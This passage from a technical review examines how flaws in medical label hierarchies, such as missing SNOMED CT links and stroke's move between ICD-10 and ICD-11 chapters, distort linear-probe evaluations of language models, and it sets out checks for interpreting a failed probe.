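He et al. treat every pair without a direct or indirect link as false. This is the closed-world assumption, which suits a train timetable, where an unlisted train doesn't run. SNOMED CT's logic instead follows the open-world assumption, under which a missing link means only that nothing in the terminology implies it. Yang et al. make the same point about their own negatives.

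In September 2019, for instance, SNOMED CT had no is-a link from "Phlebitis of the anterior tibial vein" to "Phlebitis of tibial vein", but it had one by September 2023. A model that accepted this pair would be marked wrong under the 2019 edition and right under the 2023 edition, even though neither the model nor medicine had changed.

The effect on the score is easy to calculate. Suppose that a model makes no medical mistakes, that every listed link is correct, and that the test has ten supposed negatives per true pair. If a fraction q of those negatives are really true, the model accepts them as well:

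Precision = 1/(1 + 10q)

F1 = 1/(1 + 5q)

| Supposed negatives that are true | Precision of a flawless model | F1 of a flawless model |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| 5% | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.67 |

For random negatives, q is close to zero. Even if He and colleagues' extract lacks more than two million true pairs, there are over 130 billion possible pairs, so fewer than one random negative in 10,000 would be affected. For siblings, q can be higher, because when the link from a specific concept to a slightly broader one is missing, the two often end up under the same parent, where the researchers looked for hard negatives. The hyperbolic version's precision on hard negatives was 0.905, about what a flawless model would get if 1% of the siblings were true parents. Its false positives could therefore be model errors, missing labels or both.

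Yang and colleagues tried to reduce the problem by having Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 screen a sample of the negatives. The random negatives were generally sound, but the model flagged enough of the hard ones as true or uncertain that the researchers screened the whole hard set and reported scores both with and without the flagged pairs. Without them, Qwen's score on SNOMED CT when asked directly rose from 0.733 to 0.752, and the score of NeurOWL's fine-tuned version rose from 0.862 to 0.889. However, using one language model to correct the answer key for another could remove pairs on which both make the same mistake.

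Training on such labels can reward a model for copying the omissions. Abeysinghe and colleagues' classifier had an F1 of 0.828 on a test set with equal numbers of linked and unlinked pairs. If 55% of the unlinked pairs are true is-a links, a flawless model would accept them and score only 2/(2 + 0.55) ≈ 0.78. The classifier probably beat that figure because it had learned which true links tend to be missing from SNOMED CT.

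Reversed links are a much safer source of negatives. If every viral pneumonia is a pneumonia and the two concepts are different, then "pneumonia is a viral pneumonia" must be false, whatever else SNOMED CT omits. Reversed pairs contain the same words as the true ones, so a model can't use shared vocabulary to tell them apart, although it could still guess that the longer name is the child. For sibling negatives, experts need to review only the pairs that the model accepts. In the review by Abeysinghe and colleagues, the two experts disagreed on 23 of 230 pairs, so a test should also allow for pairs with no agreed answer.

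## Stroke's change of chapter between ICD-10 and ICD-11

ICD-10 puts stroke under diseases of the circulatory system, and ICD-11 puts it under diseases of the nervous system. A probe that groups stroke with epilepsy is therefore wrong under ICD-10 and right under ICD-11. The label changed even though nobody had made a mistake, whereas a missing link in SNOMED CT is an error that makes a correct answer look wrong until the editors add the link.

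### From the circulatory system to the nervous system

A stroke is damage to the brain from a blocked or burst blood vessel. In a transient ischemic attack (TIA), the blockage clears before it causes lasting symptoms. The ICD-9 and ICD-10 codes below come from a Finnish study, *Overweight in Adolescence and Young Adulthood in Association With Adult Cerebrovascular Disease*, and the ICD-11 codes from Find-A-Code's *Cerebrovascular diseases*, a vendor's copy of the January 2026 release:

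| Version | Stroke from bleeding | Stroke from a blockage | TIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICD-9 | 430–431, circulatory | 433–434, circulatory | 435, circulatory |
| ICD-10 | I60–I61, circulatory | I63, circulatory | G45, nervous system |
| ICD-11 | 8B00–8B0Z, nervous system | 8B10–8B1Z, nervous system | 8B10–8B1Z, nervous system |

ICD-10 separated TIA from stroke, although the two differ mainly in how long the blockage lasts. According to WHO's *ICD-11 Reference Guide* (2022), ICD-10 had to group TIA with headaches, epilepsy and sleep disorders because its decimal codes left room for only 11 blocks in a chapter. ICD-11 has more room and gives diseases of the brain's blood vessels their own block.

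WHO's brief explanation for moving that block is that the revision had become "clinically driven", so conditions managed mostly by doctors other than cardiologists went to more suitable chapters. Swollen veins in the esophagus moved to the digestive chapter for the same reason. This reasoning is hard to reconcile with other parts of the guide, which state that chapters are not meant to represent medical specialties, that cause is the main basis for classification, and that a condition with two plausible places should stay where it was. Under those rules, stroke would probably have stayed in the circulatory chapter.

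Shakir, who chaired WHO's advisory group on neurology, gives a fuller history in *Stroke*. Neurologists and cardiologists agreed in 2011 to move stroke to the nervous system chapter. In September 2016, WHO's classification staff put the block back under circulatory diseases. In *Revising the ICD*, Shakir, Davis and colleagues called this a "backward step" made without consultation. The neurologists then lobbied governments. Russia's health minister, herself a neurologist, wrote to WHO's director-general, and the health ministries of Austria and New Zealand also supported the neurologists. On March 31, 2017, WHO told Shakir that stroke would go in the nervous system chapter after all.

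The neurologists argued that the symptoms of stroke, its emergency treatment and the long rehabilitation all concern the brain. Moving stroke to their chapter would also be consistent with the rest of ICD, which already listed poor blood supply to the intestines, kidneys and eyes under those organs (World Federation of Neurology, 2017). Money mattered too, since Shakir expected the new chapter to bring more resources to neurology. The arguments against the move were that the cause of a stroke is vascular and that the change would break a statistical series that went back decades.

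Both sides agreed about what a stroke is but disagreed about which of its properties should decide its chapter. Its official chapter changed twice in seven months without any new medical finding. ICD-11's definition of cerebrovascular diseases mentions both properties, describing them as "brain dysfunctions related to disease of the blood vessels supplying the brain" (reproduced in CISMeF's *Cerebrovascular diseases*).

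The new boundary separates disease in the artery from damage to the brain tissue. A symptomless narrowing of a brain artery has the code BD55, in the circulatory chapter, while a small, symptomless area of dead brain tissue belongs with stroke, according to *METACOHORTS for the study of vascular disease*. A model could encode all of these facts without any basis for favoring either chapter.

### Other diseases that moved

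Stroke is the best-known relocation, but WHO describes several others:

| Condition | Chapter in ICD-10 | Chapter in ICD-11 | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza | Respiratory system | Infections | Affects several parts of the body and matters for public health |
| Prion diseases | Infections | Nervous system | Affect only the nervous system, and many cases are inherited |
| Sleep disorders | Respiratory, nervous system and mental disorders | New chapter on sleep-wake disorders | Three specialties overlap |
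| Immune disorders | Shared a chapter with blood diseases | New chapter on the immune system | Different causes, symptoms and care, according to Harrison and colleagues |

No single principle explains these moves. ICD-11 moved influenza from the chapter for the organ it mainly affects to the chapter for its cause, and moved stroke the opposite way. WHO concedes that the division into chapters is "in some ways arbitrary" but defends it as more useful for epidemiology than the alternatives it has tested.

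Dementia nearly changed chapters as well. A 2016 draft moved it from mental disorders to the nervous system, according to EFNA's *ICD 11 comes into force, with stroke reclassified*. Bassetti, then president of the European Academy of Neurology, points out that the final version keeps the dementia categories under mental disorders but puts Alzheimer's disease in the nervous system chapter. A probe that assigns both to the same chapter will get one of them wrong.

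The chapter on mental disorders is unusual because WHO compared its structure with how clinicians group the same conditions. In one study, 1,371 psychiatrists and psychologists from 64 countries took part online. In another, 517 mental health professionals in eight countries sorted the disorders into groups and arranged the groups in a hierarchy. In both studies, the proposed ICD-11 structure matched the clinicians' groupings better than ICD-10 did. So for this chapter, some evidence about the hierarchy comes from outside the committee that wrote it.

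### From ICD-9-CM to ICD-10-CM

The American change from ICD-9-CM to ICD-10-CM, on October 1, 2015, moved fewer well-known diseases between chapters but changed far more codes. The number of diagnosis codes grew about fivefold, from roughly 14,000. Much of the growth came from adding details such as the side of the body and the stage of care. A closed fracture of an unspecified part of the neck of the femur was 820.8 in ICD-9-CM for either leg. In ICD-10-CM it is S72.001A on the right and S72.002A on the left.

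Two federal agencies, CMS and NCHS, published the official crosswalks between ICD-9-CM and ICD-10-CM, called the General Equivalence Mappings, with a separate file for each direction. Each entry has a flag that shows whether the match is exact or approximate, and most are approximate. For example, converting the ICD-10-CM fracture code S72.001A to 820.8 in ICD-9-CM loses the side of the body, so converting 820.8 back gives a code for an unspecified side. A fracture code converted to ICD-9-CM and back may therefore change.

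Researchers who use MIMIC-IV face this problem because some of its admissions have ICD-9 codes and others have ICD-10 codes. Converting all the codes to one version gives them more notes per category but adds labels that no coder assigned. Grouping codes by chapter makes most of the detail lost in conversion irrelevant, but some diseases changed chapter between versions. A TIA is in the circulatory chapter when coded as 435 in ICD-9 but in the nervous system chapter when coded as G45 in ICD-10. If a study pools the two versions by chapter title without converting the codes, it trains the probe on two different labels for the same disease.

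ICD-11 will make such mixtures more common. WHO's *ICD-11 Fact Sheet* (2026) reports that 132 countries are at some stage of implementing it, while American hospitals still use ICD-10-CM. The official chapter for stroke therefore differs between countries.

### ICD-11's Foundation and its statistical list

ICD-11 records both views of stroke. Its underlying database, the Foundation, allows a condition to have several parents, but ICD-11 for Mortality and Morbidity Statistics, the list WHO derives from it, allows only one. WHO gives reduced blood flow to the brain as an example of a condition that could go under either the vascular or the nervous system, and says the choice depends on "international agreement and legacy".

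The online version of ICD-11 shows a disease in black type under the parent where statisticians count it and in gray type under its other parents. Colon cancer, for example, counts as a tumor but also appears in gray among the digestive diseases. *Rare diseases in ICD11* shows that an early version of ICD-11 listed the whole group of cerebrovascular diseases in both the nervous and the circulatory chapters.

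The first character of an ICD-11 code gives the chapter (8 for the nervous system, B for the circulatory system), so moving a disease to another chapter changes its code. Each disease in the Foundation also has a permanent identifier, which can stay the same after a move because it refers to the disease rather than its place in the list.

The Foundation is the better label hierarchy for probing because it accepts either parent for stroke and leaves out the residual categories that the statistical list needs. But the second parents are there partly to help users find a disease where they expect it, so some of the links to them may not be true is-a relations. A researcher would have to check these links before using them.

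One check would be to compare the Foundation's parents with SNOMED CT's, since different editors maintain the two. Work to link the systems has been slow. WHO (2024) says that linking ICD-11 to other terminologies has been in its strategic plan since 2001. SNOMED International's *World Health Organization*, a page on the partnership, dates the formal collaboration to 2010. The partners first produced the map from SNOMED CT to ICD-10, then worked on a method for linking to ICD-11. In October 2024, they were still "exploring a joint sustainable framework".

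WHO would ideally link each outside concept to one entry in the Foundation, which would be more useful for probing than a map to the statistical list. Researchers could put more trust in links between entries that had the same parents in both systems.

### Remembering codes and knowing diseases

Language models have had much less text about ICD-11 to learn from. Lunardi, Roitero and Della Mea (2026), in *Probing the Intrinsic Effectiveness of Large Language Models for Medical Classifications*, measured how well eight open models, with 4 to 72 billion parameters, remember the codes of five classifications. The models received an official description and had to produce the exact code, or the reverse, without looking anything up. The best was Meta's Llama-3.1-70B:

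| Task | ICD-10 | ICD-11 |
|---|---|---|
| Description to code | 4,007 of 12,542 (31.9%) | 91 of 30,966 (0.3%) |
| Code to description | 2,131 of 12,542 (17.0%) | 0 of 30,966 |

The model was about a hundred times as likely to recall an ICD-10 code as an ICD-11 code. ICD-11 is longer and more detailed, but most common diseases appear in both lists, and a new WHO code for stroke doesn't change what the model has learned about the disease. The difference is in memory for identifiers, and a neurologist who had never seen the ICD-11 stroke code 8B20 would also fail this test on stroke.

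The results for medical models also suggest that the test measures something other than medical knowledge. MedGemma-27B, which Google trained further on medical data, got 7.1% of the ICD-10 codes right, while Mistral-Small-3.2-24B, a general model of similar size, got 19.5%. Lunardi and colleagues conclude that the gaps in recall reflect "fundamental absences in the medical knowledge encoded during training". That goes too far, because none of the questions were about a disease's causes, symptoms or relation to other diseases. The "probing" in their title means prompting the models, and they did not examine internal vectors.

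They also report little overlap between the two directions. Of the 2,131 ICD-10 codes that Llama-3.1-70B could describe, it could produce only 942 from the description. They suggest that this is a case of the "reversal curse", in which a model that has learned "A is B" fails to learn "B is A". Still, if success in one direction had nothing to do with success in the other, the expected overlap would be

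4,007 × 2,131 / 12,542 ≈ 681

so the two are related, just weakly. If the model stored each code and its title as a single fact that it could use both ways, the overlap would be close to 2,131.

Recall also depends on the prompt. Qwen2.5-72B got 3.1% of the ICD-10 codes right when asked directly and 17.6% when told to reason first. This score is a poor measure of what a model has stored, since a change of wording can raise it almost sixfold. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may recall more.

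*Do LLMs Dream of Ontologies?* (Bombieri, Fiorini and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test of four older models, three of them commercial, on 11,494 of the less detailed ICD-10 codes. OpenAI's GPT-4 produced the right code for 37% of the names and GPT-3.5 for 25%. About 30% of GPT-4's wrong answers were codes that don't exist.

To explain the differences in GPT-4's accuracy, they used Google searches to count the web pages that contain both a code and its name, then sorted the codes into 50 groups by that count. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of pages (rank correlation 0.92). The correlation is between group averages, so it would be weaker for individual codes, but it supports the view that models learn codes from pages that mention them and not from the official list. This would also explain the ICD-11 result, since few pages yet contain both the new codes and their names. Lunardi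 and colleagues found that how often a code occurs in practice only weakly predicts success. The two findings are compatible, because the codes that hospitals use most are not necessarily the ones that appear with their names on the most web pages.

Language models can reproduce the upper levels of ICD fairly well. In *Can Large Language Models abstract Medical Coded Language?*, Lee and Lindsey (2024) asked eight models to name the chapter for a range of ICD-9 or ICD-10 codes, and five made no mistakes. But when a list included invented codes, seven of the eight never followed the instruction to leave those codes unnamed. Wrong codes also tend to be close to the correct ones. Lunardi and colleagues tested 320 combinations of model, prompt, classification and direction, and in 290 of them the errors were significantly closer to the correct code than random guesses were.

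A probe that takes codes as input is biased toward ICD-10. A model trained on thousands of pages where I63 appears among other circulatory codes can place "I63" in the circulatory chapter without representing anything about stroke. Researchers have to use the disease's name to find out where a model places the disease itself.

### Swapping the labels

With diseases that moved to a different chapter, a researcher can keep the model and the disease names fixed, change only the label hierarchy, and check which version fits the vectors better. The model's medical knowledge is the same in both runs, so any difference in the score must come from the labels.

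Comparing the overall scores would not work well, because so few diseases moved. If 20 of 2,000 names change chapter, swapping the labels changes accuracy by at most one percentage point. The test should concentrate on the diseases that moved:

1. Choose diseases that are in the nervous system chapter in both versions, such as epilepsy, and others that are in the circulatory chapter in both. Leave out everything that moved. If strokes helped to define the circulatory direction, that direction would favor ICD-10 from the start.
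2. Find a direction for each chapter from some of these names and set the rest aside.
3. Measure how far each stroke name lies along both directions, on a scale where 0 is the average for diseases from unrelated chapters and 1 is the average for the names set aside from that chapter.

The scale matters because a forced choice between the chapters can hide the most likely result. Suppose that unrelated diseases have an average projection of 0.1 on both directions, that typical members have 0.9, and that "stroke" has 0.8 on the circulatory direction and 0.6 on the nervous one. A forced choice picks the circulatory chapter. The rescaled scores are

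- Circulatory: (0.8 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1) = 0.88
- Nervous system: (0.6 − 0.1)/(0.9 − 0.1) = 0.63

so the model represents stroke as largely both. Hierarchical orthogonality wouldn't settle the matter either, since a child can be at right angles to two parents at once, as the lung infections showed.

The possible outcomes have different meanings:

| Stroke scores high on | Interpretation |
|---|---|
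| Circulatory only | The model groups stroke by its cause, or has absorbed ICD-10's arrangement from its training text |
| Nervous system only | The model groups stroke by the organ it damages, and ICD-10 labels would have counted this as an error |
| Both | The model represents both properties, and the rule of one parent per disease creates the error under either version |
| Neither | The directions don't carry over to new diseases, or the model represents stroke poorly |

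None of these outcomes would show that WHO chose the right chapter. If the geometry comes from which words occur together, as Nava and Wyart argue, the result depends on whether texts mention stroke more often with high blood pressure and heart attacks than with paralysis and loss of speech.

Comparing stroke with eye injuries and influenza would narrow the interpretation. WHO considered moving eye injuries to the chapter on the eye but left them with the other injuries. If a model groups eye injuries with eye diseases as strongly as it groups stroke with brain diseases, it tends to group conditions by organ in general, and its match with ICD-11 on stroke is a coincidence. Influenza tests the opposite case, because ICD-11 moved it out of the chapter on respiratory diseases.

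The term used for the disease can also affect the result. "Cerebrovascular disease" contains a word part for each chapter, "cerebro" for the nervous system and "vascular" for the circulatory system, and "cerebral infarction" points to the brain. "Stroke" names neither the brain nor the vessels, but it has other meanings in English, so the researcher should put it in a short medical sentence and use the same sentence template for every disease.

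The age of the training text can help separate the two explanations for why a model groups stroke with circulatory or nervous system diseases. BioBERT dates from before ICD-11 took effect, so the new list probably had little influence on it. Llama-3.1-70B is more recent but has memorized almost no ICD-11 codes. If its vectors group stroke with nervous system diseases, it probably learned this from ordinary medical writing, although its training text may also have included news reports about the reclassification.

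A second version of the test could use the hospital notes that Vaidyanathan and colleagues labeled with ICD-9 chapters, which put stroke and TIA (430–438) under the circulatory system. Moving the stroke and TIA notes to the nervous system chapter and refitting the directions would show whether the two chapters become easier or harder to separate from the rest. The result could differ from the one for names, because a discharge note about a stroke is full of neurological examinations and brain scans.

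Vaidyanathan and colleagues did not try this. Song and colleagues ran a parent-child test on BioBERT that would suit disease names, but they took the upper levels of their diagnosis hierarchy from the Clinical Classifications Software, so their results don't compare the ICD chapters. Lunardi and colleagues compared ICD-10 with ICD-11, but only for memorization of codes.

Mental disorders may be an even better place to start than stroke. ICD-11 regrouped much of that chapter, so there are more relocated conditions to test, and WHO's sorting studies provide a third set of groupings, made by practicing clinicians, to compare with the two ICD versions. If a model's vectors fit the clinicians' groupings better than they fit either version of ICD, lower scores on the official labels would be weak evidence against the model.

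## What a failed probe on clinical codes indicates

Suppose that a linear probe finds the right parent for only 63% of diseases. It is tempting to conclude that the language model has no linear hierarchy of diseases. But the label hierarchy can lower a score by itself, and it can also raise one:

| Case | What the label is | Level | What can go wrong | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordNet | Categories of everyday words | All levels | Nested sets give right angles even for random categories | Too high |
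| ICD-9 chapters | Chapter of a note's primary code | Top | The note states the diagnosis | Too high |
| | | | Coding rules decide which code comes first | Too low |
| Hypertensive heart failure | Principal diagnosis, in merged groups | Single codes | The rule presumes a cause that the record doesn't show | Too low |
| | | | The test leaves out other kinds of heart failure | Too high |
| Other disorders of muscle | Whatever the siblings leave out | Subcategory | The members share no feature of their own | Too low |
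| | | | Titles share the word "other" | Too high |
| Lung infection | One of several true parents | Middle | The answer key lists only one parent | Too low |
| SNOMED CT links | Whether one concept is a kind of another | Direct and distant links | True links are missing from the key | Too low |
| | | | False pairs are easy to reject by their words | Too high |
| Stroke | Chapter in one version of ICD | Top | Another version uses a different chapter | Either |

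These errors don't reliably cancel out. If a study leaves diagnoses in the notes and also allows only one parent per disease, readers can't detect either problem from its total score.

### Five explanations and their checks

A low score has five main explanations, and each predicts a different result in some further test:

| Explanation | Check | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the knowledge | Ask the model directly | It answers wrongly however the researcher words the question |
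| The label is wrong or mixed | Score a clean subset of codes separately | The probe does well on clean codes and badly on the rest |
| The readout is unsuitable | Apply a second linear method to the same vectors | The second method succeeds |
| The model organizes the domain along another valid axis | Score the same vectors against a rival grouping | The rival fits better where the two groupings disagree |
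| The model stores the hierarchy non-linearly | Train a non-linear or hyperbolic probe of matched capacity | It beats the linear probe on new diseases |

A probe can fail on different codes for different reasons, so the checks work best on groups of codes rather than on the whole study.

### Asking the model

Recent models produce correct ICD codes often enough for direct questions to be informative. In *Call-Efficient ICD-10 Code Prediction via Supervised Candidate Generation and Selective LLM Invocation*, Kopanichuk, Kartashev and colleagues (2026) gave 1,511 short diagnoses in Russian to OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, without examples or a list of codes. It produced the right three-character ICD-10 code for 81.0% of them. Llama-3.1-70B scored only 32% in the test by Lunardi and colleagues, but that test covered the whole classification at a finer level, while the Russian diagnoses involved just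 330 different codes.

The form of the question also affects accuracy. When Alibaba's Qwen3.5-122B-A10B had to choose from ten candidate codes, it was right for 80.4% of the same diagnoses. The candidates included the correct code 93.1% of the time, and in those cases the model chose it about 86% of the time.

To explain a failed probe, a researcher should ask the model about the relation between two diseases, not about a code. The researcher might ask whether viral pneumonia is a kind of lung disease, then reword the question and reverse the names. These questions must go to the model under study, because GPT-5.6-Sol's answers are not evidence about a small open model. Outside researchers can't probe GPT-5.6-Sol itself because OpenAI doesn't release its weights.

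A wrong answer is weaker evidence that a model lacks information than a right answer is that the model has it. II-Medical-8B gave the same letter for nearly every hospital note, even though its vectors separated the ICD-9 chapters well. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto, 2026) found that answers and vectors agree more closely in other models. The task was to judge whether an answer to a medical exam question was correct. In models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, the model's probability for "Yes" separated right from wrong answers about as well as a linear probe did. In two smaller models, the probe's AUC was slightly higher, by 0.04 and 0.05.

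Before the test begins, Linear Hierarchical Encoding's knowledge filter removes the relations that a model gets wrong. Keeping them as a separate group is more informative, because readers can see how many there were and how the probe scored on them.

### Separating clean codes from the rest

A code is clean if none of the known labeling problems applies to it. It names a subtype of its parent, has only one plausible parent, and is not a residual category. No coding rule determines where it belongs, and it stays in the same chapter in ICD-10 and ICD-11. Researchers need to finalize the list of clean codes before they see the probe's results, or they will gradually redefine clean codes as the ones the probe gets right.

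Here is an example with invented numbers for 1,000 codes. The last column shows how many percentage points each group takes off the overall score, compared with 90% accuracy throughout:

| Group | Codes | Accuracy | Correct | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 490 | 90% | 441 | 0 |
| Residual | 250 | 40% | 100 | 12.5 |
| Two parents | 160 | 45% | 72 | 7.2 |
| Unknown to the model | 100 | 20% | 20 | 7.0 |
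| All | 1,000 | 63.3% | 633 | 26.7 |

The total of 63.3% hides the result for the clean codes, and it also depends on the mix of codes. With 700 clean codes and 100 in each of the other groups, the same probe on the same model would score 73.5%.

The total can rank two models in the wrong order. Suppose a probe on a second model gets only 80% of the clean codes right, but 70% of the residual ones because it detects the word "other" in their titles. If the other two groups stay the same, the second model scores 65.9% overall and looks better than the first.

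The low figures in the table need different remedies. If the probe finds one of the two true parents 90% of the time but the answer key lists only one of them, the probe matches the key by chance in half of those cases and scores 45%. Accepting either parent would raise that group's score to 90% and the total to 70.5%. Residual codes can't be fixed this way, so the researcher would merge them into their parents. The 20% on unknown codes is suspiciously high. If the model can't place these diseases when asked, the probe may be finding some of their parents through shared words.

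Clean codes may also be easier for reasons unrelated to their labels, such as representing more common diseases or having more distinctive names, so the other groups might not reach 90% even with better labels. A fairer comparison would match the groups on how often the diseases appear in text and how many words their names share with the parent's name. Small groups also give imprecise results, with a 95% interval of roughly 12% to 28% for the unknown codes, compared with 87% to 93% for the clean ones.

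If the probe fails on the clean codes as well, and the model answers questions about them correctly, neither bad labels nor missing knowledge can explain the failure.

### Changing the readout

A readout is the method that extracts the answer from the vectors. The choice of readout can change the score considerably, since Sakata and colleagues' three linear readouts scored between 0.40 and 0.75 on the same data.

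A good method can fail when fitted too broadly. When Sakata and colleagues fitted one map for all five subjects on Llama 3.1 8B, instead of a separate map for each subject and level, accuracy fell from 0.75 to 0.66 and the success rate of edits fell from 0.56 to 0.36. One map for all of medicine could have the same weakness, since a model may represent infections and injuries along different directions.

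The style of the text can also make a readout fail. Mishra and colleagues took 500 American medical exam questions and had a language model rewrite each one in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's own words, the shorthand of a clinical note, and casual internet language. They trained linear probes on the textbook versions to recognize correct answers, using four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The average AUC on new textbook questions was 0.775. Other kinds of text lowered it by different amounts:

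| Change in the text | Average drop in AUC |
|---|---|
| Medical specialties not used in training | 0.03 |
| Another writing style | 0.10 |
| Another exam collection, MMLU-medical | 0.12 |
| Another exam collection, MedMCQA | 0.21 |

Clinical notes were the hardest style for all four models. This is a concern for studies that find a direction from textbook-like disease names and then apply it to hospital records. But much of the drop came from the probe rather than the model's vectors. Training the probe on all four styles recovered an average of 0.061 AUC in the three non-textbook styles, almost two-thirds of the drop. On clinical notes, a difference of averages also beat the trained probe by 0.07, although it was the weaker method in the steering experiment on ICD-9 chapters.

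The drop on MedMCQA is harder to explain. Rewriting its questions in the format of the original exam made almost no difference (0.559 against 0.561), so Mishra and colleagues suspect the cause is how its wrong answers were written. A probe on ICD codes could likewise learn one hospital's habits and fail at another. However, these probes recognized correct answers, not disease categories, so the size of the drop may differ for ICD.

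A fixed cutoff can exaggerate how much a probe's performance drops when the style changes. For one model, the best cutoff ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 across styles. With a cutoff of 0.5, a probe could rank most cases correctly and still misclassify many of them, so a study should report AUC alongside accuracy.

Another option is to probe for distances in the hierarchy instead of one direction per category. *H-Probes* (2026) trains one probe to find a small space (five dimensions by default) where distances between vectors match distances in a tree, and another to predict depth. For ICD, such a probe could detect that two heart diseases are close together in the hierarchy even if it found no usable direction for "circulatory". It would still have the problem that steps in a clinical hierarchy are not equally large.

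### Drugs by specialty or by mechanism

A model may group medical concepts sensibly but differently from the label hierarchy. The clearest published example is *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models*, in which Marinescu, Gruber and Fajardo (2025) gave five models sentences such as "A patient takes Atorvastatin" and measured how the resulting vectors cluster. They compared grouping by medical specialty with grouping by mechanism of action. Atorvastatin and amlodipine, for example, are both heart and circulation drugs, but atorvastatin lowers cholesterol and amlodipine relaxes blood vessels.

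The measure is the silhouette score. For each drug, a is its average distance to the other drugs in its group, and b is its average distance to those in the nearest other group:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b)

A drug with a = 3 and b = 4 scores 0.25. A score near 1 means tight, separate groups, 0 means no separation, and a negative score means that the drug is closer to another group than to its own. The best layer of each model gave these averages:

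| Model | By specialty | By mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| Llama3.3-70B | 0.19 ± 0.13 | 0.07 ± 0.08 |
| Qwen-32B | 0.06 ± 0.07 | 0.03 ± 0.06 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.07 ± 0.07 | 0.07 ± 0.07 |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.05 ± 0.12 | 0.03 ± 0.09 |
| MedGemma-27B | 0.01 ± 0.10 | −0.01 ± 0.08 |

Llama3.3-70B thus groups drugs more by specialty than by mechanism. A researcher who tested it only against a hierarchy of mechanisms might have concluded that it represents drugs poorly. But the evidence is modest, because even 0.19 is weak clustering, the ranges overlap, and the other four models show little or no difference. Marinescu and colleagues measured the distances after compressing the vectors to 30 dimensions with UMAP, a non-linear method that can change how far apart groups appear. The number and size of the groups also affect the score, so a researcher could shuffle the drugs among groups of the same sizes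 and compare each grouping with its own shuffled baseline.

When an ICD probe fails, researchers should compare how well two different groupings of the diseases fit the vectors, which the study doesn't do. The label-swap experiment for stroke is one such comparison. SNOMED CT's attributes make others possible, since researchers can use them to group the same diseases by body site or by process. They should choose the alternative grouping in advance, because if they try enough groupings, one will fit well by chance.

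### Non-linear and hyperbolic probes

A model could also store a hierarchy in a form that no weighted sum can read. Marinescu and colleagues report possible signs of this for other medical information. In one middle layer of Llama3.3-70B, the vectors for patients of different ages break between 17 and 18. At some layers, the late stages of Parkinson's disease are closer to perfect health than some earlier stages are. However, UMAP can itself bend a straight line, and a straight-line fit to age was nearly perfect at the best layer of each of the five models.

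The obvious check is to train a more flexible probe, but such a probe can learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, showed how large this effect can be. They probed ELMo, an early language model, for the part of speech of each word. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. The random tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can only get them right by memorizing words. Selectivity is the accuracy on real tags minus the accuracy on random ones:

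| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Non-linear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Non-linear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large non-linear probe gained 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 on the random one. A clinical study that found this pattern would have no evidence of non-linear storage. To match the capacity of two probes, researchers adjust the size or training of the flexible one until both do about equally well on random labels. If the flexible probe still does better on real labels, for diseases it never saw in training, the advantage probably comes from the vectors.

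In the one medical comparison here, a non-linear probe with 128 hidden units raised Mishra and colleagues' AUC by only 0.037 on average. Its result was within the linear probe's margin of error in 15 of 16 combinations of model and style.

Hyperbolic probes are a natural choice for hierarchies, but many comparisons with ordinary (Euclidean) space change more than the geometry. *Peeling the Matryoshka* (2026) reports that its Euclidean probe trains 98,000 parameters on top of a frozen model, whereas hyperbolic encoders like those of He and colleagues retrain 22 to 109 million. A win for such an encoder over a small linear probe therefore wouldn't show that curvature helped.

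Hyperbolic embeddings have often lost their advantage in better-matched comparisons. *Comparing Euclidean and Hyperbolic Embeddings on the WordNet Nouns Hypernymy Graph* (Bansal and Benton, 2021) repeated an influential experiment and found that Euclidean vectors with 50 or more dimensions represent WordNet's nouns at least as well as hyperbolic ones, and language models use vectors with thousands of dimensions. In *How Hyperbolic Are Hyperbolic Vision-Language Models?* (2026), Euclidean models of images and text matched hyperbolic ones when trained with the same hierarchy objectives.

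*Hyperbolic Geometry of Reasoning* compares Euclidean and hyperbolic probes on logic problems. In DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, the Euclidean probes became much worse at the final layer, while the hyperbolic ones held up. The Euclidean probes had no such problem in Qwen2.5, an ordinary chat model. A researcher whose Euclidean probe fails at the last layer of a reasoning model should try a hyperbolic probe there, and should also try the Euclidean probe at an earlier layer, since that worked in DeepSeek-R1.

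Checking whether the distances between vectors fit a tree requires no training. Any four diseases can be split into two pairs in three ways, and adding the distances within the two pairs gives one sum for each split. In a tree, the two largest sums are always equal. For example, if two diseases come from one block and two from another, with a distance of 2 within a block and 4 between blocks, the sums are 4, 8 and 8. The corners of a square with sides of 1 give 2, 2 and 2.83, so they don't fit a tree.

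Yang, Hu and colleagues applied this test to ten models in *A Hyperbolicity Atlas of Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) and found the final layers more tree-like than the middle ones. They divided half the gap between the two largest sums by the greatest distance among the points. The triangle inequality limits that ratio to 0.5, but they reported medians of about 0.995 for one model's middle layers, so the values must come from a different formula or contain an error. They also measured distances between the words of a prompt, not between concepts, so the test has yet to be done on disease vectors.

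### Why success is ambiguous too

Hewitt and Liang's linear probe got 71.2% of the random tags right, so even a linear probe can memorize a lot. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, still presents their control task as the baseline for judging a probe's accuracy.

For clinical codes, the equivalent control assigns each disease name a random chapter that stays the same in every sentence. If the probe trains and tests on different sentences about the same diseases, and scores 85% on real chapters but 70% on random ones, much of its success could come from memorizing disease names. Testing on diseases absent from training prevents this, because the training data doesn't reveal their random chapters.

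A simpler control, training the probe on shuffled labels, doesn't measure memorization. When Mishra and colleagues did this, the probe's AUC on new questions was 0.488, close to guessing. Any vectors would give about that result, since random labels can't help with new questions. This control can reveal a leak between the training and test data, but it can't show that a probe has too much capacity.

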